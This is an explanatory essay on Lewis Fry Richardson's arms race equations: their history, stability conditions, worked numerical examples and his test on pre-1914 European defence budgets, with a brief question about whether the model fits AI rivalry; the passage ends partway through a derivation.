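# Richardson's arms race equations and whether they fit AI rivalry

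## Lewis Fry Richardson and the idea of action and reaction

The Richardson model is a pair of equations describing an arms race between two rivals. Each side adds to its arms faster the more arms the other side has, and more slowly the more it has itself. The idea that each side arms because the other does is known as action-reaction. Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), an English physicist, meteorologist and Quaker, worked out the first version of the model during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares its place in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand in economics. Most later analysts have used it to organise their thinking, and much of the work on other explanations began as an attempt to disprove it.

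### Richardson's life and publications

Richardson was the youngest of seven children in a Quaker family in Newcastle upon Tyne. He took a first in natural sciences at Cambridge in 1903 and then held several short posts in laboratories and industry. One employer, a peat company, asked him how best to lay out drains in a peat moss, given the yearly rainfall. The equations for the flow of water could not be solved exactly, so he developed ways to approximate the answer well enough, as his biographer Ashford recounts in *Richardson, Lewis Fry*. In 1913 he took charge of Eskdalemuir Observatory in Scotland, where light duties left him time to try the same methods on the weather.

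Richardson refused to fight in the First World War. According to Watson (2026), in *Lewis Fry Richardson*, he also avoided requests to work out how earth tremors might reveal the position of guns. He resigned from the Meteorological Office when it refused him leave for ambulance work, in 1916 by most accounts and in 1917 by Watson's. He served until 1919 with the Friends' Ambulance Unit, a Quaker volunteer service, alongside a French infantry division. In his rest periods he calculated a six-hour weather forecast by hand for a day in 1910. The forecast was badly wrong, giving a pressure rise of 145 millibars when the real pressure had hardly changed. He published it anyway, in 1922, and forecasters later used much the same method on electronic computers.

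At the front, Richardson also worked on a theory of war. Nautilus reports that a friend in the unit remembered him explaining "let x be the will to hate", but did not understand the explanation. Richardson finished the essay in 1919, titled it *Mathematical Psychology of War*, paid for the printing of the fifty-page booklet himself, and sent copies to his ambulance colleagues, most of whom found the mathematics perplexing.

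Richardson did very little further work on the subject for some fifteen years. He left the Meteorological Office again in 1920, when it became part of the Air Ministry, and taught, first in London and then as principal of a technical college in Paisley. He also took a degree in psychology. He returned to the subject in 1934 because the Geneva disarmament conference had failed, and in 1935 he set out his equations in letters to the journal *Nature*. Time magazine reported on them in a week when Italy was mobilising troops for possible use against Abyssinia.

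In a further letter, *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, Richardson (1938) summed up the theory as the interaction of fear with cost and with grievances. He also redefined x, which in 1935 had stood for one side's preparedness for war, as threats minus co-operation, because nations go on trading, travelling and writing to each other while they threaten. Counting the will to hate, x had now had three meanings in twenty years. Smith regards this looseness as both the model's strength and its weakness, because people can apply the model to almost any rivalry but cannot test it until they have decided what x is.

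The full version, Richardson (1939), *Generalized foreign politics*, ran to 91 pages and appeared in June 1939, less than three months before the Second World War began. Richardson retired the following year to study the causes of war full time, turning down a chair in meteorology. By 1945 he had written a 500-page book but had no publisher, so he split it in two and issued both parts on microfilm at his own expense. Edited versions were not published as books until 1960, seven years after his death. The one on arms races was *Arms and Insecurity*. Gleditsch (2019), in *Lewis F Richardson*, notes that the model had a strong revival during the Cold War, when many people believed that the East-West arms race would end in nuclear war.

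### The belief he put into symbols

The idea of action-reaction predates Richardson's equations. It was a common explanation of the First World War, and he cited its best-known spokesman, Lord Grey, British foreign secretary in 1914. Grey later wrote, in a passage Smith quotes, that "great armaments lead inevitably to war" and that arms on one side must mean arms on the others.

In *Twenty-Five Years*, Grey (1925) describes how an arms race escalates. One nation enlarges its army and builds railways towards its neighbour's frontier, and the neighbour does the same in reply. Each protests that its own measures were only precautions, and this continues until the whole continent is an armed camp. Governments justified the build-up as a way to feel secure, but Grey thought it made everybody afraid. He had watched the naval race from inside the British government. He says German shipbuilding forced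 Britain to build in answer and to tell Parliament why. The Germans maintained that their programme had nothing to do with Britain's, which Grey flatly disbelieved.

Grey had his own conduct to defend, and his account is less even-handed than his railway example suggests. He held that Germany had no reason to be afraid after 1870 but armed anyway. Richardson's equations don't assign blame. In a 1951 letter to *Nature*, he explained that they name no nations because he supposed the motives to be common to mankind, with only the numbers differing between countries. He also suspected that people often mistake fear for malice, and *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, quotes his opinion that much of what passes for aggressive intention "is really only defensiveness".

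Many scholars have rejected this account of arms races entirely. Maiolo (2021) describes a Cold War school that treated arms rivalries as symptoms of political disputes and held that they could not cause a war by themselves. This school worried instead that one side might arm too little to deter the other. The German peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith quotes, argued that the histories of individual weapons systems made action-reaction look "highly dubious, if not completely false", and that arming came mostly from pressures inside each country.

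Much policy depends on who is right. If Grey was right, a country that shows restraint will slow its rival's buildup. The deterrence school expected restraint to invite an attack. If Senghaas was right, restraint makes little difference to what the rival builds, because the rival was never responding to the other country.

### Levels, rates of change and differential equations

Richardson's version of the belief needs only a little mathematical vocabulary, and a bath is enough to explain it. The depth of the water is a level: how much there is at a given moment. How fast the depth is rising or falling is its rate of change. Suppose the tap adds 2 centimetres of depth a minute, and the plug is out, so that the drain takes water away at a rate of one tenth of the current depth per minute. In an empty bath the water rises at 2 centimetres a minute. Once it is 10 centimetres deep the drain takes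 1 centimetre a minute, so the water still rises, but half as fast. At 20 centimetres the drain removes exactly what the tap adds, and the depth stays where it is. In symbols:

rate of change of depth = 2 − 0.1 × depth

This is a differential equation, an equation for how fast something is changing. Here that rate depends on the current depth. The equation does not give the depth at a particular time, which has to be worked out step by step from a known starting depth. Starting from empty, the water rises 2 centimetres in the first minute. In the second it rises 1.8, because 0.2 drains away, bringing the depth to 3.8. In the third it rises 1.62, bringing the depth to 5.42. These figures are slightly too high, because the outflow actually changes continuously rather than once a minute, but shorter steps reduce the error. Richardson's weather forecast also replaced continuous change with small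 steps, but for much harder equations.

An arms race in Richardson's model is like two baths side by side, each with a drain and a tap that opens wider as the water in the other bath gets deeper. The depths are the two sides' levels of arms, x and y, and their rates of change over time t are dx/dt and dy/dt. The tap's response to the other bath is a side's reaction to its rival. The drain is what Richardson called fatigue, the drag that a side's existing arms put on further arming. A tap may also run a little whatever the other bath is doing, which corresponds to a standing grievance.

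Richardson tested his theory on yearly defence budgets, where the level of x is easy to confuse with its rate of change. When x is a budget, dx/dt is its growth from year to year, so a country that spends a very large but constant sum each year has a high x and a dx/dt of zero.

### What people would do if they did not stop to think

Richardson wrote in *Arms and Insecurity* that his equations merely describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Given the two sides' current levels of arms, the equations produce one rate of arming for each side. Neither side in the model has a goal, compares options or considers how the other will respond. A side whose rival has just doubled its arms builds faster, even if anyone looking two years ahead could see that the rival would match every addition and both would end up poorer.

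Grey's memoir contains a good example of the thinking that Richardson left out. Some critics held that a big conscript army would have kept Britain out of war. Grey answered by imagining a minister who set about creating one in 1905. Each year the government would have had to justify larger army budgets to Parliament, and could have done so only by pointing more and more openly to the threat from Germany. Grey argued that Germany would have attacked before the army was ready. He may have been wrong about Germany, but he was predicting a rival's response and treating it as a reason not to arm, and Richardson's two equations have no term for such a prediction.

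Richardson knowingly left strategy and prudence out of his theory, but he never claimed they were irrelevant, according to Rapoport's (1968) encyclopedia entry on him. He wanted a crude theory that worked on its own terms, so that others could build a better one on it. His theory describes the psychology of a crowd, in which individual differences average out and no foresight remains. Rapoport traces this approach to war to Richardson's years of work on the weather, where events look like chance but follow laws.

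The remark makes the model harder to test, because if two rivals fail to follow the equations, a defender can always say that they must have stopped to think. Smith complains more generally that it has never been clear what evidence would count against the theory. Based on Smith's evidence, I would argue that the only fair way to apply the model to real rivals is to ignore the "if" and ask whether they behaved as the equations predict.

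### The prisoner's dilemma

The other influential model of an arms race comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two sides decides whether to arm. Each would most like to be the only one armed. Its second choice is that neither side arms, its third is that both do, and its last is to be the only one unarmed. Arming avoids the worst outcome if the rival arms and secures the best if the rival does not, so it is the better choice either way, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. Both sides therefore arm and end up with their third choice, although they could have had their second if neither had armed.

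Rapoport puts the two approaches at opposite ends of a spectrum. The players in the game get into trouble by calculating correctly, whereas Richardson's nations get into trouble because they don't calculate at all. In its basic form, the game predicts that both sides will arm, but not how much or how quickly. Richardson's equations describe the whole course of the buildup, including whether it levels off. Rapoport also points out that the strategic view takes the players' interests as given and cannot explain why these two countries became enemies.

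For someone looking at data, the important difference is in what each side responds to. A player in the basic game arms *whatever the rival does*. A Richardson nation arms faster *because* the rival has more. Two countries that are both building up therefore fit either account, and it takes something further to tell them apart, namely evidence that one side's buildup speeds up when the other's level rises. (The contrast is less sharp when the game is played many times over, since players can then answer each other's earlier moves.)

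The remedies also differ. The usual remedy for the dilemma is an agreement that both sides can check and enforce, so that neither gains by cheating. In Richardson's scheme, more trade would help directly, because he counted co-operation as negative arms.

### Why the question arises for AI

Governments and companies now talk about artificial intelligence as a race, and spending on the chips and data centres behind it is rising quickly. The White House called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. Richardson had in mind rivals who watch each other and spend more every year, so his equations may apply to AI.

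Calling AI rivalry a "race" does not settle whether Richardson's equations fit it. Smith, following Maiolo, points out that the sporting metaphor is misleading even for weapons, because an athletic race has a start and a finish and an arms race has neither. Richardson's equations have no finishing line and nothing that corresponds to winning. They also require each side to respond to the other. Two AI companies might both spend more each year because customers keep buying, and would have done so even without the other.

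## The two equations and when they predict a runaway buildup

In symbols, the two linked baths become

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

On the right of the first equation, ky is one country's reaction to its rival, −ax is its fatigue and g is its grievance. The reaction coefficient k and the fatigue coefficient a set how strong the reaction and fatigue are. The second equation has the same terms for the other country, with l, b and h in place of k, a and g. Richardson made the reaction and fatigue coefficients positive, but grievances could be positive for a dissatisfied country or negative for a contented one.

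Suppose x and y are stocks of weapons measured in millions of pounds. Then dx/dt and g are in millions of pounds per year, while k and a are plain rates per year. With a at 0.5, a country with no rival and no grievance would let its stock run down at a rate of 50% a year and would have half of it left after about 1.4 years. The two sides don't need the same unit. If x is in pounds and y in warships, k is in pounds per warship per year and l in warships per pound per year, but pounds and warships cancel in the product kl. The test for a runaway race uses only the products ab and kl, so a change of unit can't alter the result.

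### Where the levels settle, and whether they settle at all

At equilibrium neither side is changing, so both rates are zero. The first equation then gives x = (ky + g)/a, which is the level at which the first side would stop for any given level of the rival. The second gives y = (lx + h)/b. On a graph these are two straight lines, and as Smith notes, they cross exactly once unless ab = kl, when they are parallel. Substituting the second expression into the first gives the crossing point:

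x₀ = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

y₀ = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl)

The important part is the denominator, ab − kl. To see why, follow one extra unit of arms around the loop. If the first side adds one unit and keeps it, the level at which the rival would stop rises by l/b. That increase in turn raises the level at which the first side would stop, by k/a for each unit, so the original unit comes back as kl/ab units. If kl/ab is less than 1, every round is smaller than the one before and the rounds add up to a finite total. If it is more than 1, every round is bigger and there is no total. The buildup therefore levels off only if

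ab > kl

A more formal derivation gives the speed as well. Let X and Y be the two sides' distances from equilibrium. The grievances drop out, leaving dX/dt = kY − aX and dY/dt = lX − bY. Now look for solutions in which both distances grow or shrink at a common rate r, so that dX/dt = rX and dY/dt = rY. This requires (r + a)X = kY and (r + b)Y = lX, and multiplying the two together gives (r + a)(r + b) = kl, or

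r² + (a + b)r + (ab − kl) = 0

The two solutions are r = ½[−(a + b) ± √((a − b)² + 4kl)]. The term under the square root is always positive, so both rates are real and the levels never oscillate. When ab > kl, both rates are negative and any disturbance dies away. When ab < kl, one rate is positive, and growth at that rate eventually dominates.

Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, describe the condition as "economic self-restraint" outweighing "mutual fear". Because the condition compares products, a weak reaction on one side can offset a strong one on the other. If the fatigue coefficients a and b are both 0.5, then ab is 0.25, and one side can have a reaction coefficient of 0.9 without a runaway race if the other's is only 0.2. If either side has no fatigue, ab is zero, and any mutual reaction, however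 weak, makes the system unstable.

Grievances affect how high the levels go, but they do not appear in the condition, so they do not determine whether an arms race is stable.

### A worked example

Suppose two identical sides have a = b = 0.5, k = l = 0.3 and g = h = 10. The equilibrium is stable because ab (0.25) is greater than kl (0.09). Each side's equilibrium level is (5 + 3)/(0.25 − 0.09) = 50. A side with no rival would stop at g/a = 20, so the rivalry adds the other 30.

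If both sides start at zero, each adds 10 a year at first. When each reaches 25, the reaction adds 7.5 a year, the grievance still adds 10, and fatigue subtracts 12.5, so the net rate has halved to 5. At 50, the reaction and the grievance together add 25 a year and fatigue subtracts 25, so the buildup stops.

If k and l rise to 0.7 and nothing else changes, the product kl is 0.49, nearly twice ab. While the two sides are equal, each follows dx/dt = 0.2x + 10, and because both terms are positive, the growth never ends.

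| Years after starting from zero | Each side's level, k = l = 0.3 | Each side's level, k = l = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 86 |
| 10 | 43 | 319 |
| 15 | 48 | 954 |
| 20 | 49 | 2,680 |

In the unstable case the growth rate starts high, because the grievance is large compared with the level, and it falls towards 20% a year. At 100 each it is 30% and at 1,000 it is 21%. At a steady 20% the levels double about every 3.5 years. (This is a continuous rate, like the bath's. Compounded over a whole year it comes to about 22%.)

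If the two sides start at levels of 60 and 40, a year later they are at roughly 75 and 69. The lower side faces the larger threat and carries the lighter burden, so it catches up while both levels climb.

In the stable case, suppose one side jumps from 50 to 70. Fatigue begins to bring it down immediately, but the rival reacts and climbs to almost 55 over about two years before it also declines. After ten years, both are within 1.5 of where they began.

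Close to the threshold, the stable and unstable cases would be hard to tell apart from a decade of slightly inaccurate figures. With k and l at 0.49, the two sides have a stable equilibrium at 1,000 each, while at 0.51 their levels grow without limit. Yet ten years after starting from zero, each side would be at 95 in the first case and 105 in the second.

No real country arms without limit. Richardson suggested that exponential growth could lead to war, and Smith adds that in principle it could lead to bankruptcy instead. Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues suggest in *A critique of the Richardson equations* that the endless escalation makes sense if the conflict changes its nature beyond some level, for instance because open fighting breaks out. In all these readings, the equations describe the approach to a crisis but not what happens during it.

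The unstable case also has an equilibrium, but the formula puts it at −50 for each country. Richardson had redefined x as threats minus co-operation, so a negative level means that co-operation exceeds threats. Two countries that both start above the equilibrium, say at −40, drift into an arms race, while two that both start below it, say at −60, co-operate more and more.

### Disarmament with grievances, and races without them

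If both sides scrapped all their arms, x and y would be zero, the reaction and fatigue terms would vanish, and the equations would reduce to dx/dt = g and dy/dt = h. Disarmament doesn't change the grievances or the other coefficients, so if both countries had grievances before, both would start to rearm. In the stable example, each would be back at 25 after about 3.5 years and would continue towards 50.

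If only one side disarms, it rearms faster than if both had, because it faces a fully armed rival. Its arms initially grow by 25 a year, 15 from reaction to the rival's arms and 10 from grievance. The rival responds by cutting its own arms from 50 to about 38 over a little more than two years, but it builds back up as the first side rearms. So in this model, one side's restraint leads to restraint by the other, but only temporarily.

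Arms can stay at zero only if the grievances are gone as well, which Richardson called "permanent peace by disarmament and satisfaction". If kl is greater than ab, even this peace is unstable, and a few weapons on one side would be enough to set off a race.

A race can also start between two countries that are both content, if they begin with enough weapons. Changing both grievances to −10 means that each side would prefer to disarm. With the same unstable coefficients, 0.5 and 0.7, the equilibrium is now at +50 each. If the two sides start with 40 each, they both disarm and reach zero in about eight years. If they start with 60 each, the push from the rival is 42 a year, while fatigue and contentment together pull back by only 40, so both keep arming. After ten years each has about 124.

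An observer who saw only the second pair would probably conclude that at least one of them was hostile. This case is the basis for Richardson's suspicion that people mistake fear for malice. An outsider can count a country's weapons but would find it much harder to learn whether g is positive or negative.

### Catching up and getting ahead

A country might react less to how much its rival has than to how far ahead the rival is. Richardson tried this version as well, and called it rivalry, to distinguish it from the fear in his main equations:

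dx/dt = K(y − x) − ax + g

dy/dt = L(x − y) − by + h

K and L are positive and measure how strongly each side reacts to the gap. Collecting the terms in x turns the first equation into dx/dt = Ky − (a + K)x + g. This is the original equation with K as the reaction coefficient and a + K as the fatigue coefficient, so increasing K raises both coefficients by the same amount. The stability condition becomes (a + K)(b + L) > KL. The left side expands to ab + aL + bK + KL, which is always greater than KL, so the rivalry version is always stable.

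In this version, equal sides have no gap to react to. With a = b = 0.5 and g = h = 10, each side settles at 20, the same level it would reach with no rival, however large K and L are.

Richardson concluded that rivalry alone was "not an adequate description of the interaction between nations", as *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* quotes him, because arms races do occur. He had no doubt that it had some effect. But his reason for rejecting it works only if equality is enough to satisfy each side. Suppose instead that the first side wants m₁ times what its rival has and the second wants m₂ times what the first has. Leaving out grievances and any separate fatigue,

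dx/dt = K(m₁y − x)

dy/dt = L(m₂x − y)

The reaction coefficients are now Km₁ and Lm₂, and K and L have taken the place of the fatigue coefficients. The condition for stability is KL > KLm₁m₂, or simply

m₁m₂ < 1

If each side wants a 10% lead, the product of the two desired ratios is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 and the race is unstable. The two aims are incompatible because each side would need 1.21 times what it has. The race is also unstable if one side insists on parity and the other on a 1% lead, since the product is 1.01, which is still above 1. But if one side wants a 20% lead and the other will accept 80% of its rival's level, the aims are compatible because the product is 0.96.

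K and L cancel out of the condition, so they affect only how fast the buildup goes. If both are 0.5 and each side wants a 10% lead, two equal sides grow at 5% a year, doubling about every 14 years, and neither ever gets its lead. Fatigue would slow the race. In this example, a separate fatigue coefficient of 0.05 on each side is just enough to stop the exponential growth.

In the lead-seeking version, the coefficient on a country's own level has a different meaning, because the country slows down as it gets close to what it wanted rather than because arms are expensive and tiring, as in Richardson's account. Smith lists both explanations, along with bureaucratic inertia, as possible readings of a and b, and points out that the equation looks the same in each case. Intriligator's *Some simple models of arms races* (1964) had already put Richardson's model and the ratio-goal model into a common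 form, in which a curve gives the stock of weapons each side would want for every possible stock of the other.

*Elements of Control in Alliance Force Development*, by White, an operations researcher at a NATO technical centre in The Hague, describes the same process in words and diagrams. White thought it more reasonable to assume that NATO and the Warsaw Pact were each pursuing a desired ratio between their forces than that nobody controlled the Cold War buildup, which was the impression press reports gave. Each alliance alone corrects itself, investing more when the ratio is unfavourable and less when it is favourable. But because the two alliances compete over the same ratio, both can grow continuously. White noted that some deterrence strategists might prefer this because they think peace is safest when neither side believes it has reached its desired ratio.

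Smith's example of such a rule is Britain's policy before the First World War of keeping a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. By the same arithmetic, if Britain wants to match its two rivals' combined fleets and each rival wants a fixed fraction of the British fleet, the three fleets can level off only if those fractions add up to less than 1.

### Three or more sides

With more than two countries, each one reacts to all the others. If all n parties are identical and start level, each follows

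dx/dt = (n − 1)kx − ax + g

and the buildup levels off only if a > (n − 1)k. Take a = 0.5 and k = 0.3 again. For any two of the countries, 0.3 is less than 0.5 and the pair is stable. For three together the reaction is 0.6, and the race is unstable, with growth that approaches 10% a year and a doubling time of about seven years. None of the countries has become more hostile or more nervous. Each of them simply has two rivals to react to where it used to have one. With ten such countries, k would have to be below about 0.056.

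Šiljak (1976), in *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race*, gives the exact condition for stability when countries differ from each other, borrowing it from the economics of linked markets. The race is stable if and only if every country can be assigned a positive weight so that its own fatigue, times its weight, exceeds the weighted sum of the reactions it causes in the others. For two countries, this reduces to ab > kl. The condition fails if even one country has no fatigue.

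(Beckmann and colleagues state that three identical parties are stable whenever fatigue exceeds the reaction coefficient. This is a mistake, because fatigue has to exceed twice the reaction coefficient. Their example of a stable trio, with fatigue of 0.1 and reactions of 0.05, is exactly on the borderline.)

Richardson assumed that when two countries become allies they stop reacting to each other's arms. Šiljak proves that such an alliance can never make a stable race unstable, and that it tends to lower the equilibrium levels of everyone involved, including countries outside the alliance. It can also make an unstable race stable. If two of the three countries above become allies, the condition for stability changes from 0.5 > 0.6, which is false, to 0.5² > 2 × 0.3² (0.25 > 0.18), which is true. With grievances of 10, arms would settle at high but finite levels, about 114 for each ally and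 157 for the third country.

Šiljak concedes that the country left out may react more strongly to two rivals once they have joined forces. In this example, its reaction coefficient towards each ally only has to rise from 0.3 to above roughly 0.42 for the race to become unstable again. The fear of being left out may make a race unstable even before any alliance exists. Hunter (1980), in *Mathematical Models of a Three-Nation Arms Race*, predicts an infinitely explosive race when three nations are all rivals, because each fears that the other two will combine.

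### What the equations assume

Anyone who applies Richardson's equations to a real rivalry accepts several assumptions, and some of them are easy to miss.

The first is that each side reacts to the other's *level*. A rival that has kept the same large arsenal for twenty years still pushes the other side to arm as hard as it did in the first year. Beckmann and colleagues try a version in which each side reacts only to changes in the other's level, so a constant arsenal causes no reaction. They find this version more plausible than the original. In it, if each side answers an increase with a smaller one, both return to the levels they would have chosen without a rival, which would be 20 in the worked example, not 50. In Richardson's equations, each side also reacts to the other's absolute level, so the push doubles when the rival's arms double, even if the country's own arms have doubled too.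 In Šiljak's more general model, only the relative levels matter.

The coefficients are also constant, so a change of government, a crisis or a new kind of weapon doesn't alter k or a. Faria and Martynyuk suggest treating them as an average of the political climate. That is reasonable for a few years of steady hostility, but less so for a period that includes a détente. Constant coefficients also mean that budgets have no upper limit, because fatigue increases only in proportion to the level of arms.

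In the equations, each side responds immediately to the other's true level of arms. But a real government has to find out what its rival has, argue about it and then build something, and each of these steps takes time. A long enough delay can make a race unstable even when ab is greater than kl.

The equations assume that the levels x and y can take any value and change smoothly, so they cannot represent a fleet that arrives all at once or an invention that makes the existing fleet obsolete. This limitation matters less when the levels measure a large country's total budget than when they count its battleships.

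Finally, neither side stops to think, so Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, classes Richardson models as models with no choices. The lead-seeking version is no exception. Each side has a target, but it pursues a 10% lead forever against a rival that matches every addition, and never considers whether it can achieve that lead.

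## Richardson's test on the budgets of 1909 to 1913, and why a good fit proves little

Richardson tested his equations on the defence budgets of four European powers in the years before the First World War. France and Russia were allied against Germany and Austria-Hungary. The figures, in millions of pounds, come from a survey of armaments spending that Jacobsson published in *The Economist*.

| Year | France | Russia | Germany | Austria-Hungary | Total |
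|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 48.6 | 66.7 | 63.1 | 20.8 | 199.2 |
| 1910 | 50.9 | 68.5 | 62.0 | 23.4 | 204.8 |
| 1911 | 57.1 | 70.7 | 62.5 | 24.6 | 214.9 |
| 1912 | 63.2 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 25.5 | 238.7 |
| 1913 | 74.7 | 92.0 | 95.4 | 26.9 | 289.0 |

### Four points on a line

Richardson treated each alliance as one side and assumed that the two were alike, so that k = l and a = b. Adding his two equations then gives

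d(x + y)/dt = (k − a)(x + y) + g + h

The only variable left on the right is the combined level, x + y. If the equations hold, a graph of the rate of change against the combined level should be a straight line with a slope of k − a.

Budgets come once a year, so Richardson had to estimate the rate of change. From 1909 to 1910 the total rose by 5.6, and he paired this with the level halfway between the two years, 202.0. He did the same for each later pair of consecutive years.

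| Interval | Midpoint total (£m) | Change (£m a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1909–10 | 202.0 | 5.6 |
| 1910–11 | 209.85 | 10.1 |
| 1911–12 | 226.8 | 23.8 |
| 1912–13 | 263.85 | 50.3 |

The best-fitting straight line through these points has a slope of about 0.73 a year, and every point lies within £1 million a year of it. The line accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the yearly changes (R-squared = 0.999). It reaches zero change at a total of about £195 million, though Richardson read it as £194 million.

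The pattern is easier to see if you subtract 195 from each year's total. That leaves about 4, 10, 20, 44 and 94, each more than double the one before. A line through only the first three points would have forecast a rise of about £52 million in 1913, very close to the actual rise.

Richardson showed the graph at a meeting of the British Association in Cambridge in 1938 and printed it in *Nature* that October. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes a passage from *Arms and Insecurity* in which he remained "incredulous" at how good the fit was but could find no simple mistake. He concluded that foreign politics in those years had "a rather machine-like quality", and he considered them less predictable than the moon but more predictable than an unmarried young man.

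### Threats minus co-operation

The point where the line crosses zero needs explaining. If x and y are simply the budgets, a slope of 0.73 and a crossing at £195 million make g + h about −£142 million a year. That would mean the two alliances felt strong goodwill toward each other shortly before they went to war.

Richardson avoided this conclusion through his redefinition of x as threats minus co-operation, which appeared in the same letter to *Nature* as the graph. Let U be one alliance's defence budget and U₀ its co-operation with the other, so that x = U − U₀, and similarly y = V − V₀. He assumed that U₀ and V₀ were constant. The graph is still a straight line with a slope of k − a, but it now crosses zero where

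U + V = U₀ + V₀ − (g + h)/(k − a)

He read this total as the goodwill between the alliances. He wrote that, as love covers a multitude of sins, their goodwill would just have covered £194 million of defence spending. But the alliances spent £199 million in 1909, "and so began an arms race which led to World War I".

Taken literally, this means that Europe missed a peaceful course by £5 million, or 2.5% of the four budgets. The crossing is an unstable equilibrium, so if the total had been £190 million, spending would have fallen faster and faster under the same equation.

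That is a lot to build on one number, which combines the effects of co-operation and grievances. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* takes U₀ to be one alliance's exports to the other, in pounds, so a pound of exports cancels a pound of arms spending. The budgets don't support that rate of exchange. Grievances also lower the crossing point, so if they came to £20 million a year in all, co-operation would have to be worth about £222 million to leave the line where it is. Richardson also held co-operation constant over years in which trade between the two alliances was growing.

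A more mundane explanation is that the four countries may have needed about £195 million a year to maintain their existing armies and navies, and then added new programmes on top. The graph looks the same whether the £195 million reflects goodwill, contentment or upkeep.

### The same line without a rival

The slope is also ambiguous because it gives only k − a, not k itself. A slope of 0.73 could come from a reaction coefficient of 0.73 with no fatigue, or from 1.23 with fatigue of 0.5. It could also come from no reaction and a fatigue coefficient of −0.73, which would mean that each side's spending feeds its own growth. Richardson ruled out this last case by assuming that fatigue is positive. Under that assumption k has to be at least 0.73, but the budgets alone don't show that either side reacted to the other.

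Suppose two countries have never heard of each other. Country A spends £115 million a year on its existing forces. Its spending on a new programme starts at £2 million and doubles every year because its arms manufacturers lobby effectively. Country B spends £80 million a year on its existing forces, and its spending on its own new programme starts at £3 million and also doubles every year.

| Year | Country A | Country B | Total | Midpoint to next year | Change to next year |
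|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | 83 | 200 | 202.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 119 | 86 | 205 | 210 | 10 |
| 3 | 123 | 92 | 215 | 225 | 20 |
| 4 | 131 | 104 | 235 | 255 | 40 |
| 5 | 147 | 128 | 275 | | |

The four points lie exactly on a line with a slope of 0.67 that crosses zero at £195 million. If the programmes grew 2.15 times a year instead of doubling, the slope would be 0.73. By Richardson's reasoning, the two countries are in an arms race and had goodwill worth £195 million before it began.

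Looking at the two countries separately does not help. B's yearly change always equals A's midpoint level minus 115, so an equation in which B reacts only to A, with l = 1 and no fatigue, fits B's budget perfectly even though B has never reacted to anyone.

Different causes can produce the same data, so a good fit does not show which one was at work. This is called the identification problem. Smith describes two such cases, one with a military-industrial complex in each country, as in this example, and one with two countries that are both responding to a third. More years of the same smooth growth would not solve the problem. An analyst would need an event that disturbed only one side, such as a change of government or a bad harvest, and could then see whether the other side's arming also changed.

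### What the total hides

The four countries' individual budgets changed less smoothly than their total. Germany's spending fell slightly, from £63.1 million in 1909 to £62.5 million in 1911, while French and Russian spending together rose by £12.5 million. In 1913 Germany's budget rose by 40%, accounting for more than half of the four countries' total increase that year. If it had risen by £5.7 million, as it did in 1912, the last point on the graph would have been about a third below the line through the other three.

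Richardson's assumptions can be tested on the difference between the alliances as well as on their sum. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

d(x − y)/dt = −(k + a)(x − y) + g − h

The equations fit the sum of the two alliances' budgets well, but not the difference between them. Since k − a was 0.73, k + a must be at least 0.73 if a is not negative. The gap between the budgets should then settle towards a constant, with each year's change less than half the size of the last. Instead, the gap was £31.4 million in 1909 and then 34.0, 40.7, 51.3 and 44.4, so it widened by more each year until 1912 and then shrank.

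A defender could reply that the alliances were not alike, since France and Russia spent 37% more than their rivals in 1909. Dropping the assumption that they were alike means fitting each alliance's yearly changes in spending separately, using its own midpoint spending level and its rival's. Richardson's theory requires the rival's level to have a positive effect and the alliance's own level to have a negative one.

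| | Effect of rival's level | Effect of own level |
|---|---|---|
| France and Russia | −0.76 | +0.92 |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | −0.16 | +1.44 |

All four signs are wrong, yet R-squared is above 0.998 for both alliances. Each fit estimates three numbers from only four yearly changes, so the signs don't show that each alliance calmed down as the other armed. But the table does show that a good fit to the total is weak evidence about how the alliances reacted to each other. Rattinger (1976) goes further in a note in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, saying that the pre-war figures disconfirm the two-nation model and citing a proof in his 1975 book.

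Historians can look at why each government spent what it did. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, explains that Russia could afford little after its defeat by Japan in 1905 and four years of poor harvests. Good harvests from 1909 raised the government's revenue, and much of the money went into rearmament. Germany gave priority to its navy until the winter of 1911–12, when it switched to the army after its navy had proved little use as a threat in a confrontation with France over Morocco. A war in the Balkans then led to a second German army law in 1913, which the government paid for with a one-off wealth tax that needed Socialist votes in parliament.

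A tax of that kind is hard to repeat. Extending Richardson's line gives a total of nearly £400 million for 1914 and more than £600 million for 1915, but Stevenson thinks that Germany and Austria-Hungary would have found further arms increases extremely difficult to finance, so the coefficients were probably about to change when the war began.

Some of the spending was aimed at Italy and Britain, which are not in Richardson's table, rather than at the opposing alliance. Until 1911, Austria-Hungary was building mountain fortifications and battleships against Italy, nominally its ally. Germany's navy was competing with Britain's. The budgets also don't show some of what alarmed governments. In 1910 Russia reorganised its army so that it could mobilise faster. Stevenson calls this the best candidate for the start of the land race, but Russia's budget rose by less than 3% that year.

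Stevenson nevertheless finds evidence that the alliances reacted to each other. Germany's 1913 law prompted France to lengthen military service from two years to three. Earlier, Russia's weakness had undercut those in Berlin and Vienna who wanted bigger armies. Of the three usual explanations of arms races, he thinks action-reaction fits this one better than technology or domestic politics, though he complains that it does not explain how a spiral starts. He bases this on parliamentary debates and confidential government papers. Richardson may therefore have been right about the reaction, though his graph does not show it.

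### Yearly figures and short series

Later researchers had more years of data and better statistical methods, but they still had to adapt equations in continuous time to yearly figures. How they did this matters a good deal when growth is fast. Richardson paired each change in the total budget with the midpoint level and got a slope of 0.73. Pairing it with the level at the start of the year gives 1.15, and with the level at the end, 0.54. If the total grew continuously, the correct figure is about 0.77.

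In yearly steps, the first equation becomes

xₜ = (1 − a)xₜ₋₁ + kyₜ₋₁ + g

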